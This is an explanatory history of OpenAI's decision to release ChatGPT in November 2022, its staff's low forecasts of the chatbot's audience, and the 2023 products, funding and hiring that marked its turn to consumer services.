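# OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's success and its turn to consumer products, 2022–2023

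## OpenAI before ChatGPT and the decision to release it

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in conversation. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it free online on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", its label for an unfinished product released early to gather feedback. Staff had expected a modest audience, but a million people used it within five days. By February 2023 OpenAI, which had previously sold its language models mainly to software developers, was offering the public a monthly subscription.

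What OpenAI was already doing before the launch helps show how far ChatGPT caused its turn to consumer products, meaning services for individuals rather than companies or developers. A few records date from that time, such as the launch announcement. Most of the other evidence is reporting from early 2023, much of it based on unnamed staff, and interviews that executives gave up to four years later, when they knew the outcome.

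### OpenAI in 2022

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other technology figures founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) traced the idea to a fear that Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind, would monopolise artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human intellect). The founders promised to publish their research. Altman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (March 2025) that they had no product in mind and that "the plan was to put out research papers."

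Computing costs undid that plan, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm that could take investors' money but capped their returns at a multiple of what they put in. The original nonprofit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive. Most of its members had no stake in the profits, according to a 2023 conference talk by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (IoT World Today, *The Story Behind ChatGPT*, 2023). Also in 2019, Altman became chief executive and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft later invested another $2 billion, which neither company had disclosed before Kahn reported it in January 2023.

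OpenAI's business was small. In 2020 it began to sell access to its language models through an API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets developers build the models into their own software. It set up a group named Applied to run this business. An engineering manager who joined in October 2020 later wrote in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?* that the group was "brand new" at the time. Altman told Stratechery that the API did "fine", though customers had built real businesses on it only in advertising copy. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, against a net loss of $544.5 million.

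The commercial effort was small but deliberate. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z, an OpenAI investor, that the company had made "a strategic decision a couple of years ago to pursue a product" because it did not think it could develop the technology in a laboratory without feedback from users. Former employees gave Kahn a less flattering account, saying that pressure to concentrate on language models grew after Microsoft's first investment because those models could make money soonest. OpenAI already had a consumer success in DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures and was a hit in the summer of 2022, as Roose (2023) noted in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. But OpenAI had not yet pitched its language models to the general public.

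### How OpenAI built the chatbot

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and answer questions. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was powerful but awkward to use. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the work on ChatGPT, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that such a model continues whatever text it receives, so a user who typed a question might get more questions back. To get an answer, the user had to write an elaborate prompt with worked examples.

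The remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came from OpenAI's safety researchers. It trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Murati told a16z that the original reasoning was that people who write down a goal for a machine tend to use some proxy for what they want, and a wrong proxy could be dangerous, so it is safer to let human judgments supply the goal. Schulman told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that the first paper in this line dealt with Atari games and simulated robots, and that later work applied the method to summarising text. In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a model it had trained with RLHF to follow instructions. The company collected prompts from API customers, had contractors give feedback, and fine-tuned the model on the results, meaning it trained the model further on a smaller, more specialised set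 of data.

Meanwhile, a second project had turned towards conversation. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (December 2024) traces ChatGPT's origin to December 2021 and WebGPT, a tool that searched the internet and wrote answers. Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, told Patel he had concluded that question-answering belongs in a chat because people want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes has to ask for clarification. His team began building a conversational assistant on GPT-3.5, the family of models that succeeded GPT-3 and finished training in early 2022. The assistant could browse the web at first, but the team later played that feature down because the model already contained so much knowledge.

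In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described the training that followed:

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on the mixture.
2. Trainers then chatted with the resulting bot. OpenAI picked out some of its messages at random, generated several alternatives to each, and asked trainers to rank them. From these rankings it built a reward model, a second program that scores a reply according to how well a human would probably rate it.
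3. An algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, adjusted the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI went through this process several times.

The raters' preferences shaped how the bot wrote. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven (2023) in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the bot began sentences with "As a language model trained by OpenAI" because raters ranked such lines highly, not because anyone told it to. Trainers also liked long answers that looked thorough, so the bot became wordy. The dialogue format made the raters' task easier. Schulman told Patel that "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" was a confusing assignment for both the model and the raters, whereas people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk.

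Very little of this was new technology. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had an easier and better-behaved way to use a model that its paying customers already had. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models "had been available on the API for almost a year", which fits the early-2022 date in the launch post. Schulman added that ChatGPT and its predecessors did not differ much on standard benchmarks. When Patel asked whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT from what OpenAI already sold, Schulman thought that a developer able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close", though it would have taken several rounds of training and would not have been trivial.

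### The debate over timing

OpenAI also had a much better model, GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. Schulman told Patel that people at OpenAI "forgot about chat for a little while". The company set aside about six months for safety work on the new model. Three people with knowledge of the company told Roose that the plan was to release GPT-4 in early 2023 with a few chatbots, and Altman's later account matches theirs.

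Nobody was sure what the existing chatbot was for, either. Early testers did not know what to talk to it about, Brockman told Kahn. The team debated turning it into a tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping it broad, according to The Verge. He seems to have lost that argument for a while. In February 2023 Forbes reported, in a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025), that "Altman and company" had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of tools for particular domains. Those tools failed to catch on inside the company, and OpenAI lacked the right data to train expert bots. Brockman told Kahn that returning to the general chatbot was almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

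Some OpenAI staff wanted to hold ChatGPT back. GPT-4 was nearly ready, and a chatbot built on it would clearly be more impressive. Two of ChatGPT's developers, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, told The Verge that colleagues wanted something more polished, having watched other companies' half-finished bots fail. The most recent example was Galactica, a language model that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had withdrawn after three days because it produced false research.

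But some executives worried that rivals would release their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, Roose reported from unnamed insiders. The rival they feared was reportedly Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers, many of them safety specialists, had founded in 2021. This is a second-hand rumour, and is evidence only of what people at OpenAI believed, not of what Anthropic was about to do. Altman expressed a similar concern in an email to the board on 1 October 2022. He proposed releasing a small language model that people could run on their own computers "before Stability or someone else does", referring to the company behind a popular image generator. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and which Willison reproduced, concerns a different product, but it makes a competitive motive for ChatGPT easier to believe.

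Executives have since offered various other reasons. Murati told a16z that the original intent was to get feedback from researchers that would help make GPT-4 safer and more reliable. Altman told Stratechery that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface at the same time would have felt to the public like a machine passing the Turing test, which judges whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation, and that he preferred to spread the shock over two releases. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman said he had wanted to test the company's servers before GPT-4 needed them. These motives are compatible, but the wish for feedback has the best support, because OpenAI stated it in the launch post and Roose's sources repeated it within about two months, when there had been little time to revise the story. Kahn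 also suggested that the launch may have helped a fundraising round then in progress, but OpenAI called the timing a coincidence.

### Who decided

Accounts differ on who made the final decision to release ChatGPT. Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman pushed for an early release alongside Altman and, in mid-November, made the final decision to launch on November 30.

Altman told Stratechery that some people wanted to release the chatbot but most did not, "so finally I just said, 'Let's do it'". Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), drawing on the New York Times, also said that Altman approved the launch, two weeks before it happened. Roose wrote that unnamed "top executives" changed their minds in mid-November.

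Altman's memory of the dates conflicts with other accounts. He thought the decision came shortly after Thanksgiving (24 November) and remembered returning from a holiday to find the team ready to launch. Roose reports that staff received the assignment thirteen days before the release, around 17 November, and the developers remember cancelling their Thanksgiving plans because of it. Altman may have confused the decision with the final approval to launch.

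The versions conflict less than they first appear to, because Altman probably approved a release that the head of the project had argued for and then scheduled. Still, both sides have some reason to remember it their own way. Fedus and Kim had worked on the chatbot with Schulman, and Altman was describing his own foresight about a product that had since made his company famous. In every account, a handful of people made the decision quickly, despite a good deal of doubt among their colleagues.

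### The safety judgment and the launch

OpenAI applied roughly the same safety standard to ChatGPT as to its earlier models. "We didn't think of this model as a completely new risk," Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven. GPT-3.5 was already in use, and staff considered it safe enough. The new training had also taught the chatbot to refuse many improper requests.

Staff did some extra red-teaming, deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Leike said that everybody at OpenAI tried to break ChatGPT, and that outside groups did the same. They got unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. Schulman worried most about factuality, because the model made things up. He thought ChatGPT should be ready to release if it did better than the language models already available. He said it was "a bit more factual and safe", based on "our limited evaluations".

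That reasoning holds up reasonably well for the model's individual outputs, but less well for the scale of its use. A flaw that a few thousand developers can work around is more serious when it reaches millions of people, many of whom will believe a confident answer, and a comparison with GPT-3.5 on the API could not measure that difference. Agarwal said the risk "felt fine" for a research preview, so the safety judgment depended partly on the same modest expectations as the rest of the release.

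OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. It said this was hard to fix because the reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The company presented the release as a step in iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems early and improving them based on how people used them. It also held a contest for useful feedback, offering up to $500 in API credits.

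The final sprint took two weeks. Kim told The Verge that most of the system existed by then but nobody had tested its security, and much of the effort went into red-teaming. Shortly before launch, OpenAI made a snap decision to shorten the working name, "Chat with GPT-3.5", to ChatGPT. On 30 November OpenAI published its post and Altman announced the chatbot on Twitter, calling it "an early demo". The team held its launch meeting in a small room, and Fedus remembered thinking, "Okay, cool. I guess it's out there now." According to a report in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quoted, many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, and at least one member of the nonprofit board learned of it from Twitter.

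## What staff expected and why they misjudged its reach

### Forecasts before the launch

The day before the launch, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he expected ChatGPT to get "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes." Business Insider reported the remark a year later, citing the New York Times. Brockman's is the only public forecast with a named speaker, a date and exact wording. But it is a guess about attention on Twitter, which can't be converted into a number of users.

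Other employees guessed the number of users directly. The Verge reported a poll on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, in which most people predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Somebody suggested a million, and colleagues called that wildly optimistic. The Atlantic had reported in November 2023, in a passage that Willison quoted, that one employee remembered a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000.

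If the poll and the pool were the same event, these accounts conflict, because one includes a guess of a million and the other's highest guess is 100,000. There may have been two contests, or the million may have been a passing remark, not a bet. Both accounts also appeared after the outcome was known. The Atlantic's article, by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, but its account of the betting pool comes from only one of them.

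The forecasts were far too low in both accounts. Altman announced a million users on 5 December, five days after the launch, so the usual guesses in the poll were too low by a factor of 20 to 100. The best guess in the betting pool was already too low by a factor of at least ten, and was further off by the end of the full week it covered.

OpenAI's preparations fit the low guesses. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that he would not have shipped the chatbot just before a holiday week if he had known it would be big. He had planned to come back after the break and see what people wanted from an AI assistant. On OpenAI's own podcast (OpenAI, 2025), Turley and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, recalled that nothing was set up to run a product. The company ran out of graphics chips and database connections, and put up an error page with a humorous poem about being down.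 Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that even the login system became a bottleneck. This lack of preparation is weaker evidence of low expectations than it looks, because a team with two weeks to prepare could hardly have built for millions of people even if it had expected them.

### Counting the users

The claim that ChatGPT reached a million users rests on OpenAI's own statements. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, could find no source for it except Altman's tweet. He saw no strong reason to doubt the number, but noted that the statement was imprecise and that Altman had an interest in promoting the product. Brockman said instead that more than a million people had signed up, according to a press report quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz. The difference matters because a count of sign-ups includes people who registered, tried ChatGPT once and never came back.

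Estimates for early 2023 run from 5 million to 100 million:

- Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023), which describes a visit to OpenAI in mid-January, gave its own estimate of more than 5 million users.
- The Verge put the total at more than 30 million two months after the launch.
- The bank UBS estimated about 100 million monthly active users for January, meaning people who used the service at least once that month. As Lenz's *ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch* explains, UBS worked from data by Similarweb, a firm that estimates traffic to websites, and OpenAI did not supply the count.

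Part of the gap is due to timing, since the audience was growing so quickly that two weeks could make a large difference. Differences in method probably also contributed, because an outside estimate of web traffic may count one person twice if she uses a phone and a laptop, and may include people who couldn't get in because the site was full. Forbes found that users were still being turned away in January.

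In November 2023, Mollman (2023) repeated the largest estimate without its qualifications, writing in *Who is Ilya Sutskever* that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in under two months. According to a news report quoted by Lenz, a later study by OpenAI's economic research team found only one million weekly active users (people who used the service at least once that week) a month after the launch. If this is right, either growth in January was extraordinary or the outside estimates were too high. Korzekwa also doubted the common claim that ChatGPT had broken the record for growth, since the mobile game Pokémon GO seems to have grown faster, but he still considered ChatGPT an outlier.

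Any of these figures leads to much the same judgment of the forecasts, because even Forbes' 5 million is a hundred times the top of the range most people gave in the Slack poll.

### What the developers said in March 2023

The fullest early account comes from Heaven's interviews in MIT Technology Review, published three months after the launch. He spoke to John Schulman, Jan Leike, Liam Fedus and Sandhini Agarwal, who had all worked on ChatGPT. All four were surprised by its success, but two had expected it to do reasonably well.

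Schulman had thought people would find ChatGPT intuitive and "expected it to gain a following", but not "this level of mainstream popularity". In the days after the release he kept checking Twitter, where screenshots of ChatGPT filled his feed. Fedus knew that there had been many attempts at a general-purpose chatbot and thought the odds were against this one, but the private test had given the team confidence that people might enjoy it. Agarwal said that how much people used it surprised everyone. Leike said he would love to know what was driving the chatbot's spread, but "we don't know".

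The developers' main error was underestimating how many people would use ChatGPT. A following of 50,000 enthusiasts would have fit what Schulman said he expected and matched the top of the usual range in the poll.

Staff also misjudged what people would do with the chatbot. Schulman said he had underestimated how much users would probe its politics, and that better choices of training data might have reduced the problem. Agarwal said the chatbot's popularity had made some flaws critical, including its biases and how easily users could word prompts to get around its refusals. The team knew about these flaws before the launch but had not expected so many people to look for them.

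Agarwal called ChatGPT a "research preview", the label OpenAI used in its launch post. The more familiar "low-key research preview" comes from later accounts. According to The Atlantic, the phrase became a joke inside the company, and employees put it on laptop stickers. Repeating the joke for years may have made them more likely to remember modest expectations than grander ones.

### What the executives expected

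Brockman was harsher than the developers. "None of us were that enamored by it," he told Forbes in February 2023, in an interview that Willison quoted. He added that nobody had found it really useful. "None of us" is an overstatement if Schulman and Fedus described their own views accurately a month later, but it matches the forecast Brockman had made in November.

He gave a fuller explanation to Stratechery in September 2026. He said his "prediction error" was not expecting people to love GPT-3.5. OpenAI already had GPT-4 when ChatGPT launched, and he said it was obvious from the first conversation that GPT-4 would change the world. By his account, he expected the public to take to a chatbot, but only once it ran on GPT-4. He said this nearly four years after the launch, but OpenAI's original plan to release its chatbots with GPT-4 suggests that the company did see the new model as the more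 important release.

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then the chief scientist, described his doubts to Heaven in an interview for MIT Technology Review in October 2023, separate from the March article. According to a translated copy, Wallstreetcn's *OpenOpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), he was slightly embarrassed to admit that he had not known whether ChatGPT was any good. It answered factual questions wrongly, and he expected people to find it dull and ask why OpenAI had made it. On the night before the launch, according to OpenAI's podcast, Sutskever put ten hard questions to the model and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable, and the company was still debating whether to go ahead.

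Altman sounded more hopeful in his launch-day thread, which Willison reproduced, writing that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think". This is good evidence of his views at the time because he wrote it before he knew the outcome. But he was predicting the success of talking to computers in general, by voice or text, rather than of ChatGPT, which he called an early demo with many limitations in the same thread. He could believe in the interface and still expect a small audience for the first version.

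He seems to have done that. In January 2023 he told an interviewer that he had expected about a tenth of the users and hype, according to Tech Monitor. If he meant the first million users, he had expected about 100,000, which was far too low but higher than most of his colleagues' guesses.

### How little the private test could tell

OpenAI had some evidence of demand before the launch. Turley's team had given a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and he emailed each of them every day to check in. Fedus told The Verge that about 10% of them used it daily, though he could not remember the exact figures.

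Ten per cent of 50 is five people. In a random sample of the public that size, five daily users would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 3% and 22%. This sample was also far from random, because the 50 knew people at OpenAI and may have wanted to please them, and a daily email from the head of product reminded them to log in. Two of the keenest were company founders who, as Christina Kim recalled, talked to the bot for 12 to 16 hours a day. These two alone could have made up nearly half of the daily users.

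A more basic limit was that the test measured only whether people kept using a chatbot they had been given. The forecasts concerned how many strangers would hear about it and try it, which a closed test could not measure because the testers were not passing it on to the public. The team later came to see the 10% as a sign that the product would last, but at the time it could just as easily be read as a sign that the other 90% did not need it.

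Other early users gave mixed signals. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had about 200 testers for the unreleased chatbot and had to pay them to use it. He thought signs of real demand were visible up close but not from a distance. Schulman told Heaven that people who tested earlier versions over a few months had positive impressions. The two groups may have been different or overlapping, so the accounts do not necessarily conflict. In his 2025 interview with Stratechery, Altman mentioned another clue, which was that developers kept chatting for fun with the models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page built for trying them out rather than for casual chat.

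### Why they were wrong

Insiders most often explain the misjudgment by saying they had got used to the technology. "We work on these models so much, we forget how surprising they can be," Agarwal told Heaven. Altman and Brockman both said later that staff who had tried GPT-4 no longer thought much of GPT-3.5. Nobody made that comparison in Heaven's article, but OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4, so its employees could hardly have discussed it with a reporter.

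Altman's comments from January 2023 suggest another way familiarity misled him. Tech Monitor quoted him as "genuinely confused" that ChatGPT had surprised people. He reasoned that GPT-3 had been available for almost three years and that the step from it to ChatGPT should have been predictable. When asked why ChatGPT had surprised everyone, he replied "I genuinely don't know," according to the transcript *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (StrictlyVC, 2023). He seems to have assumed that the public had been following along, but most people had never tried a language model.

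Staff were unimpressed because they were already familiar with the technology, but that alone does not make their forecasts foolish. Outsiders had been able to use much the same models through the API for almost a year without a craze following, so anyone who predicted ChatGPT's audience from that record would have guessed low. The record could not show how people would respond once they no longer had to be developers to use the models.

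OpenAI's measurements also failed to show how much easier ChatGPT was for beginners to use. It scored little better than its predecessors on benchmarks. Test writers supply the prompts for these, so a model that needs an expert to prompt it can score as well as one that understands a beginner. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent" and that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth. These improvements barely affect benchmark scores but greatly help people who have never written a prompt. Fedus said the conversational training data had turned out to have a big positive effect.

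Sutskever also attributed the chatbot's appeal to convenience, since OpenAI had put its existing technology in a simple interface and made it free. This is the most convincing account of why the public came, but OpenAI introduced the dialogue training, the web page and free access together, so it is unclear which mattered most. The Verge noted that some early users on Reddit were shocked that the chatbot was free, so the price was probably a large part of its appeal.

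Staff also had discouraging precedents. They regarded chatbots as a backwater of machine learning with no successful examples. OpenAI had demonstrated one earlier in 2022 at Build, Microsoft's conference for developers, and it generated almost no interest. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta had withdrawn Galactica. The Build demonstration had met with indifference and Galactica with contempt, and Kim told The Verge that the team expected one or the other for ChatGPT. But neither precedent was a close match. A conference audience watches somebody else use the chatbot, and much of ChatGPT's attraction lay in typing one's own question. Galactica failed because people cared enough to try it and complain about its false research, so its failure was little evidence that nobody wanted to talk to a machine.

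Staff recognised ChatGPT's faults but overestimated how much they would matter to users. Fedus said the bot "couldn't even do arithmetic", and Sutskever judged it by its answers to hard factual questions. OpenAI's researchers were testing the model as a step towards artificial general intelligence, and by that standard five good answers out of ten was a poor result. But people didn't need a reliable source of facts to get a limerick or a draft email, and Turley told The Verge that early adopters were comfortable with the bot's limitations and expected to check its answers.

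ChatGPT's success was partly luck that nobody could have forecast. The launch coincided with NeurIPS, the leading academic conference on AI, where people soon talked of little else. Users in Japan overloaded the site within hours, while the researchers slept. Each screenshot on Twitter advertised a free product that the next person could try within minutes. When users attract more users like this, a small difference at the start can change the final number tenfold, so even a well-informed forecaster could have been far off. That makes the closest guess in the betting pool fairly forgivable, but it is a weaker excuse for the guesses of 10,000.

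### What hindsight may have changed

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who already knew that ChatGPT had succeeded. It flatters them to remember being surprised, because that makes the success look more remarkable and the crashes and known flaws easier to excuse. But Brockman's pessimism is hard to dismiss as a later invention, because his recollections from February 2023 and September 2026 agree with the forecast he made before the launch.

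It is much less certain when staff realised how big ChatGPT was. Fedus told The Verge that the team understood this the next day. Turley remembered it taking longer. On the first day he wondered whether the dashboard was broken, and on the second he thought ChatGPT might be a local craze among Japanese Reddit users. On the third he was sure it would die off, and on the fourth he concluded that it would change the world. He added that everyone remembers that time slightly differently.

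Altman's account has changed the most, with the emphasis moving from his mistake to his foresight. In January 2023 he wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated". In March 2025 he told Stratechery that many colleagues had expected a flop but "I thought it was going to do well". The two statements are compatible, since an audience of 100,000 would have counted as doing well in November 2022, and he conceded that nobody had foreseen the actual numbers.

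Altman also told Stratechery that he had recognised the pattern by the fifth day. Each night, when traffic fell, colleagues said the craze was over, and each day the peak was higher. He said he had watched companies such as Airbnb and Dropbox take off, so he called the staff together and warned them that things were about to get very crazy. Andrew Mayne, the host of OpenAI's podcast, remembered a different speech at the company's Christmas party, several weeks after the launch. In his account, Altman told staff that it had been exciting to watch but that, the internet being the internet, it was going to die down. Mayne thought everyone there had felt the same. He was also speaking from memory, two and a half years later, but he told the story on the company's own podcast, and it makes Altman look like a poor forecaster.

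## What products, money and hiring show about the change of strategy

Readers can check these memories against the products OpenAI released in 2023 and the money and staff behind them. This evidence shows what the company sold and to whom, but not why, and the company wrote most of the announcements to attract customers.

### The releases of 2023

OpenAI first tried to earn money from ChatGPT as it had from earlier products, by selling to developers. In mid-January, Kahn reported, it announced a waiting list for paid access that would let customers build the chatbot into their own products. It made a bigger change on 1 February, when *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) offered individuals a "pilot subscription plan" at $20 a month. Subscribers got access at busy times, faster replies and earlier access to new features. Everyone else could still use ChatGPT for free.

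The subscription was partly a way to pay for ChatGPT's heavy use. Bloomberg noted at the time that OpenAI was still looking for a business model to cover its running costs. Altman had put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per interaction, according to Kahn, so $20 would have paid for about 220 to 2,000 interactions. OpenAI said the income would help keep the free version available. It was also still considering cheaper plans, business plans and "data packs", which suggests that it had not settled on a strategy.

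On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 and gave Plus subscribers access to it in ChatGPT (Capelouto, 2023, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*). The $20 subscription now included a better model as well as priority access.

Nine days later OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside information and services. One of the company's own plugins searched the web through Microsoft's Bing, so the chatbot was no longer limited to what it had learned up to late 2021, according to *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps* (2023). Another ran computer code. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) lists plugins from the travel site Expedia, the grocery service Instacart and the restaurant-booking site OpenTable among the first 12 outside plugins.

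By June, Altman had conceded that the plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning that there was no strong demand for them in that form. His remark comes from a blog post that its publisher later took down, but it survives in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (Willison, 2023). Willison used the browsing and code tools every day but had found no outside plugin worth keeping. OpenAI seems to have been trying things quickly to see what worked, rather than carrying out a long-prepared consumer plan.

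A free iPhone app followed on 18 May, first in the United States. It accepted spoken questions and synced conversations across devices. OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT app for iOS* (2023) suggested using it for cooking advice, travel plans and gift ideas, and promised answers "without sifting through ads or multiple results", a clear criticism of search engines. The app put OpenAI's own product on people's phones, whereas under the API business most people could use its language models only through other companies' software.

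On 28 August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies. It had no limits on the use of GPT-4 and gave administrators control over staff accounts, and OpenAI promised not to train its models on customers' data. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) that teams in over 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had already adopted ChatGPT. A footnote explains that this is the share of those companies with accounts registered to their email addresses, so one employee's account could have been enough for a company to count. The figure is poor evidence of business adoption, but it suggests that many office workers had signed up on their own before their employers bought anything.

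With Enterprise, OpenAI also reversed something Brockman had told Kahn in January. He had said that hiring thousands of salespeople "might actually change what this company is" and that it was "pretty amazing" to have a partner, Microsoft, that had already done so. Seven months later, OpenAI was inviting companies to contact its own sales team. It had not hired thousands of salespeople, as far as anyone has reported, but it had begun to compete with Microsoft for customers.

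On 25 September OpenAI began letting Plus and Enterprise customers speak to ChatGPT and show it pictures. Almost all the examples in OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) are domestic, such as photographing the fridge to decide on dinner, asking for a bedtime story, and getting hints for a child's maths homework.

The year's last big set of releases came on 6 November at OpenAI's first developer conference. Altman opened it by recalling that the company had shipped ChatGPT as "a low-key research preview, and that went pretty well", which drew laughter, according to the transcript of OpenAI's keynote. The company introduced GPTs for the public, customised versions of ChatGPT that a subscriber could make without writing code. In *Introducing GPTs* (2023), OpenAI promised a store for them within the month, and later a way for their makers to earn money.

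OpenAI also continued to serve developers, its original customers. It announced a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, at a third of GPT-4's price for input text and half the price for output text, along with tools for building assistants. But several of the features developers got that day, including image input and the image generator DALL-E 3, had reached ChatGPT subscribers first. Similarly, subscribers could use GPT-4 in March, but OpenAI opened it to all developers only in July.

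Before ChatGPT the order was the reverse, and developers had models much like ChatGPT's for almost a year before the public did. This reversal is the clearest sign in the product record that OpenAI's priorities had changed. Concern about misuse, rather than a change in priorities, may explain part of it. OpenAI said it was limiting its new synthetic voices to ChatGPT's voice chat at first because people could use them to impersonate others. A company can control such misuse more easily in its own app than in thousands of apps made by others. This explains the voices better than DALL-E 3, which was an improved version of something developers already had.

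### Money, staff and users

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a larger partnership in January 2023. The usual figure for it, $10 billion, comes from reporting. Kahn wrote "as much as $10 billion", and Bloomberg described the deal as "said to be worth" that sum. Documents that Kahn saw set out how the companies would divide any profits once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their money:

1. Microsoft would take 75% until it had earned back the $13 billion it had put in over the years.
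2. Its share would then fall to 49%, until it had made a profit of $92 billion. Other investors and OpenAI's employees would also be entitled to 49%, up to about $150 billion.
3. After that, the shares would go back to the nonprofit.

OpenAI would have to make more than $17 billion in profit to complete the first step, and nearly $190 billion more to complete the second. It had taken in less than $30 million the year before. Terms on this scale show that by January both OpenAI and Microsoft were at least allowing for an enormous business, but they aren't evidence that ChatGPT gave them the idea, because Microsoft had already invested $3 billion and OpenAI was already raising money when the chatbot came out.

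The same leaked documents show why OpenAI needed the cash. For 2022 it projected spending $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on everything else. The total is $544.5 million, the same as the net loss Kahn gives, so his figure probably leaves out revenue and the real shortfall was nearer $515 million. Computing and data alone cost about 14 times what the company earned.

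OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. In August 2023, press reports said it was on course for about $1 billion that year, five times its forecast and roughly what it had expected for 2024. This projection came from unnamed sources and did not separate subscriptions from sales to developers and companies. Plus would have needed about 3.3 million full-year subscribers to supply the extra $800 million alone. That is plausible for a service with ChatGPT's audience, but much of the extra revenue could have come from other sales.

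OpenAI's staff also grew, from around 300 in January 2023, according to Kahn, to about 770 in November, when the board dismissed Altman, according to press reports. Both are journalists' figures, but the increase is too large for small errors to matter. In his 2025 interview with Stratechery, Altman said that OpenAI went in six months "from basically not a company to a whole big company" and had to hire people and build corporate departments to keep up. "Not a company" is an exaggeration, since OpenAI had been selling its models since 2020. The totals also do not separate new product staff from new research staff, so on their own they are evidence of growth but not of a change of direction.

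At the November conference, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly active users and that 2 million developers were using its platform, according to Gizmodo's *Biggest Moments From OpenAI’s DevDay*. UBS's figure of 100 million for January was an estimate of monthly users. If OpenAI's figures are right, ChatGPT had about 50 weekly users for every developer on the platform less than a year after its launch.

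### Whether ChatGPT caused the turn

Altman's and Sutskever's accounts both suggest that OpenAI began looking for revenue two or three years before ChatGPT. In *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), a talk hosted by Sequoia, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI, Altman said that after GPT-3 the laboratory was heading towards models that would cost a billion dollars each, and needed a business to pay for them. It chose the API because "we couldn't figure out what to build", and hoped that somebody else would. Sutskever dated the pressure slightly earlier, telling Kahn that working with Microsoft had created an "expectation that we do need to make some kind of a useful product".

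OpenAI's first product for the public was DALL-E, as Altman pointed out when an interviewer at Sequoia said it was ChatGPT. OpenAI had at first limited access to DALL-E 2 for fear of misuse. A former employee told Kahn that the company dropped those limits as soon as rival image generators from Midjourney and Stability AI appeared, while OpenAI said that careful testing had given it confidence in its safeguards. If the former employee is right, competition was already speeding up OpenAI's consumer releases before ChatGPT came out. But DALL-E changed the company much less than ChatGPT did. Altman remembered it as "doing okay", and OpenAI's revenue stayed small in the year of DALL-E's success.

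OpenAI had already planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4, which is a more serious problem for the claim. Altman told Stratechery that the company had been talking about a chatbot since before the API. OpenAI's March 2023 announcement of GPT-4, which Willison (2023) quoted, mentions six months of work on making the model behave as intended, which suggests that preparations began before ChatGPT's release.

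So if OpenAI had cancelled the November launch, it would probably have offered the public a better chatbot a few months later. Altman thought that launching with GPT-4 would have been "a mega, mega viral moment". In that case, ChatGPT brought the turn to consumer products forward by perhaps one season. But nobody has described the planned product in detail. It might have been a free website, a paid service, or a service that OpenAI supplied mainly through Microsoft. The company was short of computing power and thought its best model was much more valuable than GPT-3.5, so it would have had good reasons not to offer GPT-4 for free.

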